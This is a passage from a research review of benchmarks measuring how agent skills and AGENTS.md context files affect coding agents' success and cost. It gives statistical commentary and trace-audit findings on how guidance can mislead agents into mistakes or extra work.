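Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a task that starts at 60% can't gain 67 points. Li and colleagues therefore also report a normalised gain, the share of failures that skills remove:

```
normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)
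```

A skill that halves an agent's failure rate raises its pass rate by 45 percentage points on a task that starts at 10%, but by only 5 points on one that starts at 90%. Measured in points, the same skill looks nine times as useful on the harder task. Some tasks in SkillsBench remain unsolved even with skills, so a low starting pass rate doesn't guarantee a gain.

The losses in version 1.1 are less informative. Li and colleagues examined nine tasks on which skills lowered the pass rate by 1.9 to 7.4 percentage points. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so even the largest loss is only four runs, which could easily be chance.

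### SWE-Skills-Bench

Software engineering gained the least from skills in SkillsBench, and a benchmark devoted to it shows almost no gain. For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with public skills and built tasks to fit them. The first version had 49 skills and, according to *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), about 565 tasks. In that version, 39 of the 49 skills brought no improvement.

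The current version has 98 skills. Han and colleagues paired each one with a real code repository and had a language model write ten requirements that exercise the skill, and tests for each one. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, for 3,920 pairs of runs. In the runs with the skill, the harness always loaded the full skill. The score is the share of a requirement's checks that the code passes.

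The average score was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. In 69% of the pairs, the runs with and without the skill had identical results. Han and colleagues then tested whether each skill's ten differences favoured one direction more consistently than expected by chance. Four skills significantly improved results, two worsened them, and the other 92 had no detectable effect.

Some of the six significant results may be due to chance, since a 5% threshold could produce about five among 98 skills that had no effect. Two effects are large enough to take seriously. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3%, and a skill on asynchronous Python lowered it from 83.2% to 66.2%. The other four skills each changed the score by less than five points.

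The Viper skill helped because the requirements included using the Viper library. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill, but wrote their own configuration loader in half of the 40 runs without it. In some of the cases where skills did harm, agents followed a skill's template instead of the task's explicit instructions.

Most skills had no detectable effect, even where agents had room to improve. Of the 92 skills without a detectable effect, 35 covered requirements on which unaided agents scored below 80%, and 20 of those 35 changed the score by less than two points. Evidently, the agents' failures were not due to a lack of anything in the skill. However, with one run per condition and ten requirements per skill, the benchmark could easily miss a modest benefit.

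### WebDev-Skills-Bench

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) found that skills made agents slightly worse at web development. Their benchmark, WebDev-Skills-Bench, takes its tasks from Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. The tasks in a project build on one another, and the agent gets two attempts at each. If both fail, the project ends and the remaining tasks count as failures.

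Yang and Fan selected 31 public skills and judged all 1,550 combinations of skill and project by hand. They kept the 117 in which the skill covered the project's main technology. The harness put the skill's main file in every prompt and left any other files in the agent's workspace. Four models each ran the 117 combinations three times.

With a matching skill, the share of tasks completed within two attempts fell by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.3 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, 2.0 for DeepSeek-V4-flash and 1.3 for GPT-5.1. Only GPT-5.1's interval includes zero. Token use rose by 72% to 91% for three of the models. It rose by 394% for DeepSeek, partly because its runs without a skill often ended early and used few tokens. The share of combinations that improved ranged from 17% for Qwen to 36% for DeepSeek.

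Web-Bench labels its tasks as easy, moderate or challenging, and the easy ones come early in a project. The table shows the change in points that skills produced at each level, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Easy | Moderate | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5.3 (−10.0 to −0.7) | +3.3 (−2.7 to 8.9) | −2.6 (−11.5 to 6.4) |
| GPT-5.1 | −4.0 (−7.8 to −0.4) | −7.5 (−23.3 to 7.5) | +6.6 (−12.2 to 22.7) |
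| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −10.7 (−16.7 to −5.4) | Too few runs | Too few runs |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −7.3 (−14.6 to −0.5) | +11.7 (0.4 to 24.3) | +0.8 (−10.0 to 10.4) |

With skills, all four models did worse on easy tasks, and all four intervals exclude zero. On moderate and challenging tasks, some results are gains and others are losses, and the only interval that excludes zero is for a gain. There is little data on these tasks because many runs end before reaching them.

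Yang and Fan explain the loss on easy tasks by "retry lock-in". An agent often fails an easy task on the first attempt because of some small choice, then succeeds by choosing differently. A skill that prescribes the choice can prevent this. In their example, Sonnet built a form titled "Create Blog" and gave the submit button the same label, which made the test fail because it couldn't distinguish the two. Without a skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" and passed. With a skill for the React framework, which advises that a button should restate its action, Sonnet renamed it "Create Blog Post". This label still contained the title's words, so the test failed again and the project ended at task 4.

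That one run lowered the average for this combination from 55% to 40%. Without the skill, the project had continued to task 11, so the label made the agent miss several later tasks as well as task 4. Web-Bench chains its tasks, which magnifies early harm, so the loss on easy tasks might be much smaller if each task stood alone. Retry lock-in is a plausible mechanism, but Yang and Fan illustrate it with one trace and don't count how often it happens.

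### Harm from length and harm from content

Yang and Fan also ran a length-matched control, using an irrelevant skill within 5% of the matching skill's length. They could then split the total change into two parts:

```
effect of length  = score with irrelevant skill − score with no skill
effect of content = score with matching skill − score with irrelevant skill
```

| Model | Total change | Effect of length | Effect of content |
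|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

For Sonnet and Qwen, an irrelevant skill caused most or all of the loss that a matching skill caused, so shorter skills should help them. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the extra length did little harm and most of the loss came from the skill's content, so they would need better skills rather than shorter ones. Without the irrelevant-skill control, all four models would have appeared to have the same small loss.

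The evidence for harm from length is stronger than the evidence for harm from content. The intervals for Sonnet's and Qwen's length effects exclude zero, but Yang and Fan report no such interval for the content losses of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. Sonnet's overall score also varied by about four points between repeats of the same condition. The control is imperfect because an irrelevant skill still contains instructions that an agent may try to follow, so some of the apparent harm from length could come from those instructions.

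When a skill helped, its content was usually the reason. Depending on the model, 60% to 95% of the combinations that improved with the matching skill also did better with it than with the irrelevant skill.

Yang and Fan then tested which parts of a helpful skill matter by taking five combinations in which the skill had helped on average and deleting one part at a time. The complete skills raised the score by 5.1 points. Warnings about what not to do, which they call anti-patterns, contributed 3.1 points, positive rules contributed nothing, and sample code lowered the score by 0.7 points. Sample code also used the most tokens, and removing it saved about 34,500 input tokens per run.

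Sample code raised DeepSeek's score by 8.3 points but lowered Sonnet's by 15.3, a difference that the average doesn't show. The advantage of warnings is significant in a test that counts individual tasks, but that test treats the tasks as independent, and they aren't, because one failure ends a whole project. When the results are averaged by model and project, the interval for the advantage runs from −3.3 to 9.8 points.

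### Whether a skill's effect carries over to other models

Yang and Fan found almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.12) between a skill's effect on one model and its effect on another. In an extreme case, a database skill raised Sonnet's score on one project by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 each. In SWE-Skills-Bench, the correlations between skills' effects on different combinations of model and harness range from −0.11 to 0.21. When Han and colleagues moved the same model from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to Claude Code, 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse.

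Both papers conclude that a skill's value depends on the model. But chance would produce low correlations even if every model responded to skills in the same way. For two equally noisy sets of measurements,

```
observed correlation = true correlation × reliability
```

where reliability is the share of the variation between skills that is real and would recur in a second set of runs. If only a fifth of the variation is real, two models that agree perfectly will show a correlation of 0.2. Neither paper reports how well a model's results agree with its own on a second run, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between models is noise.

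One case in SWE-Skills-Bench is more convincing because the traces show why the score rose. A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41 points. Without the skill, this agent installed the tools it needed to run its tests for only four of ten requirements. With it, the agent installed them for all ten. The other three agents already did so for nine or ten, so the skill had little to add.

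### Skills that agents write from past tasks

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that agents write after doing real work, which is closer to what the engineer in the O'Reilly article recommends. One type of agent wrote one skill from each completed task. The other divided each task into subtasks and wrote a skill from each subtask. The agents stored the skills as text notes or Python functions, and the harness retrieved the five that best matched the new task or subtask. The tests covered 11 models and 809 tasks from three benchmarks of everyday apps, office documents and data science.

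| Skills in use | One skill per task | One skill per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.8% |
| Text | 20.9% | 26.7% |
| Code | 18.0% | 25.3% |

Skills from whole tasks lowered average success, while skills from subtasks raised it slightly. A record of a whole task tends to be useful only for that task, whereas many tasks share subtasks such as logging in or finding a file. The effect can be large for a strong model. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 68% of AppWorld tasks without skills, 52% with code skills from whole tasks, and 78% with code skills from subtasks. The average differences were smaller, and the half-point gain from subtask code skills is too small to mean much.

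Feng and colleagues also divided the tasks into easy, medium and hard, using the benchmarks' own labels or, for the office tasks, the number of apps involved. Whole-task skills lowered success in nearly every group, and subtask skills raised it in most. A skill's scope mattered more than the task's difficulty, and overly specific skills were no less likely to lower success on hard tasks than on easy ones.

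They propose a score that estimates a skill's usefulness from its text and a set of task descriptions, without running the agent:

```
utility = specificity × abstractness
```

Specificity is the probability that the skill resembles its closest task more than two random tasks resemble each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's similarity is spread over all the tasks. A note about one customer's lost parcel would be specific but not abstract, while advice to read instructions carefully would be abstract but not specific. Feng and colleagues ranked tasks by the average utility of the skills retrieved for them, and the whole-task agent's success rate rose from 14.0% in the lowest group to 24.5% in the highest. They also split a library of skills in half by score and reran the agent with each half. The agent did better with the higher-scoring half, which makes it less likely that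 the score only identifies easy tasks.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks selected their tasks and skills very differently. SkillsBench accepted 87 of 400 proposed tasks. Reviewers compared runs with and without skills before accepting a task, and the rules excluded tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Its skills came from the top quarter by quality and averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Its gain of 16.6 points is therefore an estimate of what a good skill adds to a task that needs one. Yang and Fan combined popular skills with tasks that others had written for another purpose, which is closer to what happens when a developer installs a skill and leaves it on.

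Skills helped less in SWE-Skills-Bench partly because unaided agents already passed 76.6% of its checks, which left fewer failures to fix. In the February version of SkillsBench, skills removed about 21% of all failures, and the same proportion would add 5.0 percentage points in SWE-Skills-Bench. The field also explains part of the gap. Skills removed only about 7% of the software engineering failures in SkillsBench, which would correspond to a gain of 1.6 points in SWE-Skills-Bench. The actual gain was 0.3 points. The comparison is rough because one benchmark scores whole tasks and the other scores individual checks, but it suggests that the starting point and the field explain most of the gap. The quality of the skills may also contribute.

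*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports that rewriting skills for the current task substantially restored the performance lost to poor selection, provided that the original skills were reasonably relevant and well made. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, retrieval and rewriting together raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

Results may also depend on whether the agent can choose to open a skill. Agents in SkillsBench 1.1 could leave a skill unopened, while the harnesses in SWE-Skills-Bench and WebDev-Skills-Bench always loaded it. An agent that can ignore an unnecessary skill avoids most of its drawbacks, but none of these benchmarks compares the two arrangements.

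### Three meanings of difficulty

Whether guidance helps more on hard tasks depends on how difficulty is defined. SkillsBench sorts tasks into tiers by the hours a human specialist needs but reports no results by tier, so the question is still open for that definition. Difficulty can also mean a later position in a chain of tasks. By that measure, WebDev-Skills-Bench shows reliable harm early in the chain and no reliable benefit later, though the chain itself exaggerates the early harm.

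The evidence that skills help more on harder tasks is strongest when difficulty is measured by the agent's own pass rate without skills. The largest gains in SkillsBench were all on tasks that agents almost always failed without skills, and an agent that almost always succeeds has little room to improve and more room to get worse. But healthcare and software engineering tasks had the same pass rate without skills and very different gains, and many skills in SWE-Skills-Bench made no difference for agents that were failing some of the checks. A low pass rate therefore leaves room for a large gain but doesn't make one likely. The pass rate also depends on the agent as much as on the task, so the same task may be hard for one agent and easy for another.

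The time a person needs for a task and an agent's pass rate on it can also give different estimates of its difficulty. A clerk can look up a parcel in a minute, but an agent that hasn't been told to write dates day first may get the lookup wrong every time.

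## Tests of standing context files in code repositories

A context file such as AGENTS.md is in the prompt whether or not the task needs it, whereas an agent may never open a skill. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a study that found instruction files in 90.6% of repositories with settings for coding agents. Claude Code added direct support for AGENTS.md in September 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). Controlled tests have found that context files have little effect on how many tasks agents complete, and have produced conflicting results on time and cost.

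### Success and cost with four agents

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of model and harness on two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks based on GitHub issues from 11 popular Python repositories. None of those repositories has a context file written by its developers, so the researchers built a second set, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories that have one. The developers' files average 641 words. A model wrote the task descriptions and most of the tests for CTXBENCH, and the researchers checked them by hand and loosened the tests for 25 tasks.

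Each agent attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file generated by its own recommended setup command. On CTXBENCH, it also attempted each task once with the developers' file. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the agent's code passed every test.

| Tasks | Context file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
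| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Machine-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CTXBENCH | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CTXBENCH | Machine-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CTXBENCH | Developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

Machine-written files lowered average success slightly on both sets, and developer-written files raised it by 2.4 percentage points, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Average success was about 4 points higher with developer-written files than with machine-written ones (the paper's "7%" is a relative figure), with a p-value of 0.038. This was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The results for individual agents are even less certain, because each has a standard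 error of about 4 points on CTXBENCH.

Gloaguen and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion in earlier versions of the paper. In one abstract, they wrote that context files "generally reduce task success rates". InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (2026) reported an average loss of 3% with machine-written files and a gain of 4% with developers' files. In a later abstract, on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, Gloaguen and colleagues reported "no improvement". In the latest version, they call both effects marginal and give the significance tests. Some advice still reflects the early wording. Osmani (2026) warns in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* that generated files hurt performance, but the current data show only that they don't reliably help.

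The rise in cost is much clearer. Machine-written files raised the average cost of an attempt by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. GPT-5.2's cost rose the most, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task with the developers' files. Even if the 2.4-point gain is real, it is only a 4% relative improvement, so the average cost per correct task still went up.

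### Why the cost rose

The agents spent more because they followed the files' instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a context file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens. Removing the section on testing from the machine-written files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on CTXBENCH, with no detectable effect on success.

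Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files did not meaningfully help any agent find the right code sooner, even though many of the files describe the repository's layout. They counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. With context files, that number rose for GPT-5.1 mini, which searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

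One reason is that the repository already contains most of this information. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, machine-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test to save money. A generated file may therefore be worth having in a project with no other documentation.

### Savings on small changes

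*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that context files saved time. The researchers had Codex, running gpt-5.2-codex, recreate 124 merged code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, median time fell by 28.64%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Input tokens, which make up most of the total, did not change significantly.

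The tasks may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and used only context files that covered conventions, architecture and a project description. They suspect that such files reduce how much agents need to explore the repository, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured this more directly and found no reduction.

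Lulla and colleagues also did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. An agent that stops early or skips its tests would look efficient by their measures, so the result shows that attempts were faster but doesn't establish that the agent produced correct code more efficiently.

### Three ways to supply the same guidance

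Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, measured correctness and efficiency together, using tests from real code changes in three Python repositories. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, each three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 scored runs. The agent had no context file in the first condition, always had the whole file in its prompt in the second, and could open topic pages from a wiki on demand in the third.

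| Guidance | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Comparing the last two rows does not isolate the effect of how the text was delivered, because the wiki was roughly 10 times as long as the context file in one repository and 18 times as long in another. But neither the context file nor the wiki produced a detectable gain.

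Because a study can miss a real difference, Khatri ran an equivalence test, which requires the whole 95% interval for a difference to lie within a chosen margin. The intervals all fell within 10 points of zero for Claude Code and within 15 for Codex. In Khatri's simulations, however, a study of this size detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect required 120 to 200 tasks.

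These two results are compatible because most of the tasks were too easy or too hard for the guidance to matter. The agent passed them every time or never, and these differences of zero narrowed the intervals. The bounds therefore apply to this mix of tasks and could be wider for another. On four tasks that Codex sometimes passed, it succeeded in 58% of runs without guidance and 42% with either kind of guidance, a difference of only two runs in twelve.

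The borderline tasks also differed between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both attempted, six had mixed results for one agent while the other always passed or always failed. On one task, Claude Code passed all nine runs and Codex passed six. On another, Claude Code passed four and Codex none. If researchers choose tasks that are borderline for one agent, another agent may have little room to improve or get worse on them.

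Khatri suggests this could explain why earlier studies disagreed. It probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the two studies above, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure correctness and three of the four models Gloaguen and colleagues tested were not Claude models.

### Missing knowledge or missing skill

To find out why the guidance didn't help, Khatri examined four near-misses, in which the agent's code failed one to four tests. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly. A third required difficult reasoning about types. In the fourth, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure instead. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked the skill to implement the changes, not knowledge of the repository.

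Khatri then reran two of these tasks with both agents under all three conditions, for a total of 36 runs. Codex failed every run, and Claude Code failed every run of the task with the badly connected check. On the token task, Claude Code passed two of three runs without guidance, one with the context file and none with the wiki. The real context file therefore never helped an agent pass a task that it always failed without guidance.

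This is good evidence about these files, but the line between knowledge and skill is less clear than it seems. The sentence "refresh tokens before they expire" might have been enough for the fourth task, and a team that had already settled on this design could reasonably put it in its context file. Khatri acknowledges that the study didn't test text written to supply a specific missing fact.

The study does contain one example of a useful fact. The context file for opshin, a specialised compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file always in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it read the same text on demand. Average time per attempt fell from 45 minutes to about 34 with either form of the warning.

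Khatri found this pattern after the main analysis and in only five tasks, so it needs to be replicated. Codex showed no such saving. But the mechanism is easy to understand, and the warning could save the agent time without making it a better programmer.

### When random rules seem to help

One experiment appears to show a large benefit from almost any context file. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it had solved in one or two of three trial runs. It solved 50.0% of them without rules and 56.9% to 63.8% with seven rule sets. Rules chosen at random from public files did as well as expert ones, and rules for the wrong kind of software also beat the baseline. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of instructions makes the agent more careful.

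No single set of rules was significantly better than the baseline, so the paper's argument relies on all seven having scored higher. But all seven were compared with the same 58 runs without rules, and if those runs scored low by chance, every set would look good. In the next experiment, the baseline averaged 60.3% over three repeats on the same tasks, and only two of the seven sets had scored above that.

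Zhang and colleagues also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18. The three rules whose removal did the most harm were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and the four whose removal helped most were all positive instructions. This pattern resembles Yang and Fan's result for warnings in skills, but it comes from only 35 tasks and disappears with a stricter threshold for counting a rule as helpful or harmful.

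In contrast, *A good AGENTS.md is a model upgrade* (Zhenylenko, 2026), from the coding-tool vendor Augment Code, reports a test in which long lists of prohibitions made the company's agent check irrelevant rules and leave work unfinished. Pairing each prohibition with an alternative worked better. Neither study settles whether rules should be written as instructions or prohibitions.

### The case for a short file of non-obvious facts

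Many developers objected that the experiments had tested the wrong kind of file. One developer quoted by InfoQ argued that a context file is mainly for knowledge that the model lacks and can't quickly infer from the project, and that teams collect this knowledge by watching agents fail. On this view, a small average gain from files of mixed quality is a reason to write better files. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, also recommends recording facts that affect the agent's work and aren't obvious from the code.

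One of the paper's authors replied in mustaphah's thread *Evaluating AGENTS.md* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The author broadly agreed about what belongs in a context file but pointed out that the gain was not consistent across models.

The objection is partly right. None of these studies separated facts an agent could have inferred from facts it couldn't. In the parcel example, an agent can learn the date format from the carrier's code if that code is in the repository. If the format is defined only on someone else's server, a line in the context file may be the agent's only way to learn it before making a call.

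An average over many tasks can also hide the value of such a line. If a fact turns guaranteed failure into success on one task in twenty, it raises the pass rate by only 5 points, an increase that Khatri's study had almost no chance of detecting.

Other parts of the objection fit the data less well. The developer described the public projects as mostly small and recent, but the CTXBENCH repositories averaged 3,337 files per task and each had at least 400 pull requests (proposed code changes). Keeping a file short doesn't seem to improve success on its own. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and success, and opshin's 248-word file saved time without raising the pass rate.

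Developers in the thread also said that passing tests is a poor measure, because a context file should make an agent follow the team's conventions. Zhenylenko compared agents' work with changes that senior engineers had approved. The same file improved adherence to good practice by 25% on a bug fix and reduced completeness by 30% on a larger feature. Augment Code ran each task once with the file and once without, so chance may account for some of these differences.

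Better agents could also change the results. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. A context file can do little to improve the success of agents this strong on such tasks, but they still can't infer a rule that appears nowhere in the repository.

The most direct way to test a particular fact, described by a developer in the same thread, is to add a line only after the agent fails, undo the agent's changes, and run the task again. One rerun is not enough, however. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, compared a twelve-line file with no file on two tasks. On the harder task, the first run with the file was 44% slower and 41% more expensive than the first run without it, but the medians of five runs showed savings of 9% to 10% with the file. Griffiths did not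 score whether the code was correct.

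## Trace studies of how injected text misleads agents

A pass rate can show that an agent did worse with a skill, but not what it did differently. To find that out, researchers read traces, which record every tool call, result and piece of written reasoning in a run. They usually compare the trace of a run with the skill to the trace of a run without it.

### Pairs of runs on the same task

An audit published in August 2026 examined runs of SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench for harm caused by skills. The auditors paired each suspect run with a reference run of the same task that used either no skill or another skill on the same subject. If the suspect run failed and the reference run passed, the pair was a candidate functional failure. If both passed, but the suspect run more than doubled either token use or time and increased the other, the pair was a candidate cost regression. The auditors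 then compared the traces and dropped ambiguous cases and those in which the test was narrower than the task.

This left 307 cases that they attribute to a skill: 125 functional failures and 182 cost regressions. In 87 of the functional failures, the reference run used another skill. In those cases, one skill did worse than a similar one, but the agent might also have failed with no skill.

### Failures with relevant skills

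| How the skill led to failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent implemented a required element wrongly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent's environment differed from the test's, or a recommended component didn't work there | 13 |
| Preparation and checks used up the budget | 4 |
| The skill's description gave a wrong idea of when to use it | 2 |

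The auditors group the first, second and fifth rows as faults in carrying out the task, and these account for 68.8% of the failures. Nearly all the skills were on the right subject, but the agent made mistakes because it treated their examples and defaults as requirements of the task.

One case involved a demonstration program that answers questions from retrieved documents. It went wrong in four steps:

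1. The task required the user to be able to set the length of the passages, their overlap, the number retrieved and the language model's parameters.
2. The skill's example showed how to set the first three but not the model's parameters.
3. The agent followed the example. It wrote command-line options for the three retrieval settings and none for the model.
4. The test for configurable model parameters failed. In the reference run, the agent had included a field for the model's name.

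The link to the skill is convincing here because the program has the same gap as the example. The link is weaker in a spreadsheet case, where the task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so every value was 100 times too small. The reference run got this right, but the auditors quote no line of the skill that recommends a bare ratio, and an agent can make this mistake without being misled. Outside a benchmark, this would also have been a silent failure.

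A relevant skill can also lead an agent to check the wrong thing. On a task for openpyxl, a spreadsheet library, the agent decided that the repository's copy was too old, installed a newer one and tested its work against that. The work then failed the benchmark's test, which used the repository's copy.

Similarity scores can't screen out such skills. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that tested lesser-known Python libraries) compared task instructions with the descriptions of the skills that agents had used. The average cosine similarity was 0.721 where access to skills had helped and 0.719 where it had done harm.

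Comparing tasks and skills in more detail may work better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, broke both down into basic operations, then ranked relevant skills by how many of the task's operations they supported. The pass rate with the top-ranked skill was 4.35 to 5.80 points higher than when skills were ranked by relevance, or about one more task solved of the 23 tested.

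### Work the task didn't need

| Source of the extra cost | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests and checks after the main work | 67 |
| A long skill text in every model call | 43 |
| A heavier way of building the result | 30 |
| Installing or repairing a fragile component | 22 |
| Exploration before starting | 17 |
| Opening the skill's additional files | 3 |

Excessive procedure (the first, third and fifth rows) accounts for 62.6% of the cost regressions. Most of the cost came from extra steps, so shortening a skill would address only part of the problem.

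A trace in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a regression unfolds. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 SWE-Skills-Bench tasks, once with a skill and once without. In one task, the agent added a company valuation example to QuantLib, a library for financial calculations. Without the skill, it made four calls to create a folder and write the program, a build file and a README. With the skill, it first spent five calls looking through existing examples, then made the same four calls. It then made ten more to edit another build file, list the new folder, count the lines in its files and search the code for function names. Both runs scored 90% on the tests, but the run with the skill used 6.8 times as many tokens.

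Zhou and colleagues conclude that the skill kept the agent working after it had finished the task. That is plausible, but the excerpt of the skill they print lists kinds of financial analysis and prescribes none of these checks. The edit to the other build file may also have been an improvement that the tests didn't measure.

The cause is easier to see in a trace from Chen and colleagues, in which an agent in the simulated household ALFWorld had to put a tomato on a microwave. The agent took a tomato from the fridge, then called a skill for heating objects, although the task didn't require heating it. Next it put the tomato down on a countertop and called the heating skill twice more. Both calls failed because the agent was no longer holding anything. It then picked the tomato up, heated it again and placed it on the microwave. The run counts as a success, although it took 18 steps instead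 of about six.

A skill can also make an agent stop too soon. One skill in Zhou and colleagues' set ends with an instruction to commit and document the work. The agent with this skill stopped there and scored 80%, while the agent without it kept testing its program and scored 100%.

The auditors also built a tool, SkillTriage, that automatically assigns causes to confirmed cases. Its broad category matched theirs for 93.6% of functional failures but only 79.7% of cost regressions. A cost regression often has several possible causes, such as a component that breaks during a round of tests, so the counts for its individual causes are rougher than those for failures.

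### Chance differences between runs

A pair of runs holds the task fixed, so a hard task can't be mistaken for a harmful skill. The traces also show where the runs parted, which gives a specific explanation to test. But an agent can pass and fail the same task under identical conditions. If a skill has no effect and the agent passes a task with probability *p*, then

```
chance that the skill run fails and the reference run passes = (1 − p) × p
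```

For a task that the agent passes half the time, this is 25%. If three equally good skills each get one run on that task, there will be at least one pass and one failure 75% of the time. The auditors started their search for differences between skills from such mixed results. They found 245 failed runs on tasks that another skill run had passed, and kept 87 after reading the traces. This removed many doubtful cases, but nobody knows how many of the 87 runs failed by chance.

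Agents often pass a task on one run and fail it on another, even when nothing in the setup changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. They estimate that Devstral-2, an open coding model, would solve 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% all five times, so about 27% of tasks would produce both passes and failures. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, so two traces will differ whether or not a skill had any effect.

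Cost also varies between runs of the same problem. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each problem and found that the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. Two runs picked at random would usually differ less, and the auditors counted a regression only when both time and tokens rose, but some of their regressions could still be ordinary variation. The expensive runs in Bai and colleagues' data also involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which could be mistaken for excessive procedure in a run with a skill.

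Zhou and colleagues call their comparison descriptive rather than causal because they ran each condition once. Their token counts support this caution. On one task, the run with the skill got the same score as the run without it but used 1% as many tokens. Chance or a logging fault is a likelier explanation for so large a difference than the skill itself.

A stronger test is to rerun the decision in question. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that restores an agent to its exact state before a chosen step, changes one thing or nothing, and lets it continue many times. For the question-answering program, a researcher could return to the moment before the agent wrote its options, delete the skill's example, and count how often the missing setting appears. The researcher would need enough runs, because a 10% difference on a single task may be noise even with ten runs on each side,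 according to *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026).

Chen and colleagues use a simpler form of replay to train agents. They start from the same point in a run, make the agent call a skill in some continuations and skip it in others, and train the model on the better choices. On ALFWorld, a small Qwen model succeeded in 78.9% of tasks without skills and 75.8% with them. After training on these choices and on whole successful and failed runs, it reached 86.7% and made 0.44 skill calls per task instead of 2.55.

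### How often skills do harm

The 307 cases show how skills can do harm, but the auditors searched for harmful pairs, so the counts don't measure how often skills do harm. Nor do they establish that omitted requirements are the most common failure in ordinary use, because the tasks and tests determine which failures a researcher can see. The audit also covers only one agent and one model.

Cheng and colleagues ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with nine combinations of model and harness, and on 32 of the tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance probably accounts for some of these reversals, as it does for the low correlations in other benchmarks. But in their traces, agents struggled to carry out a procedure recommended in the skill that a stronger model might manage easily.

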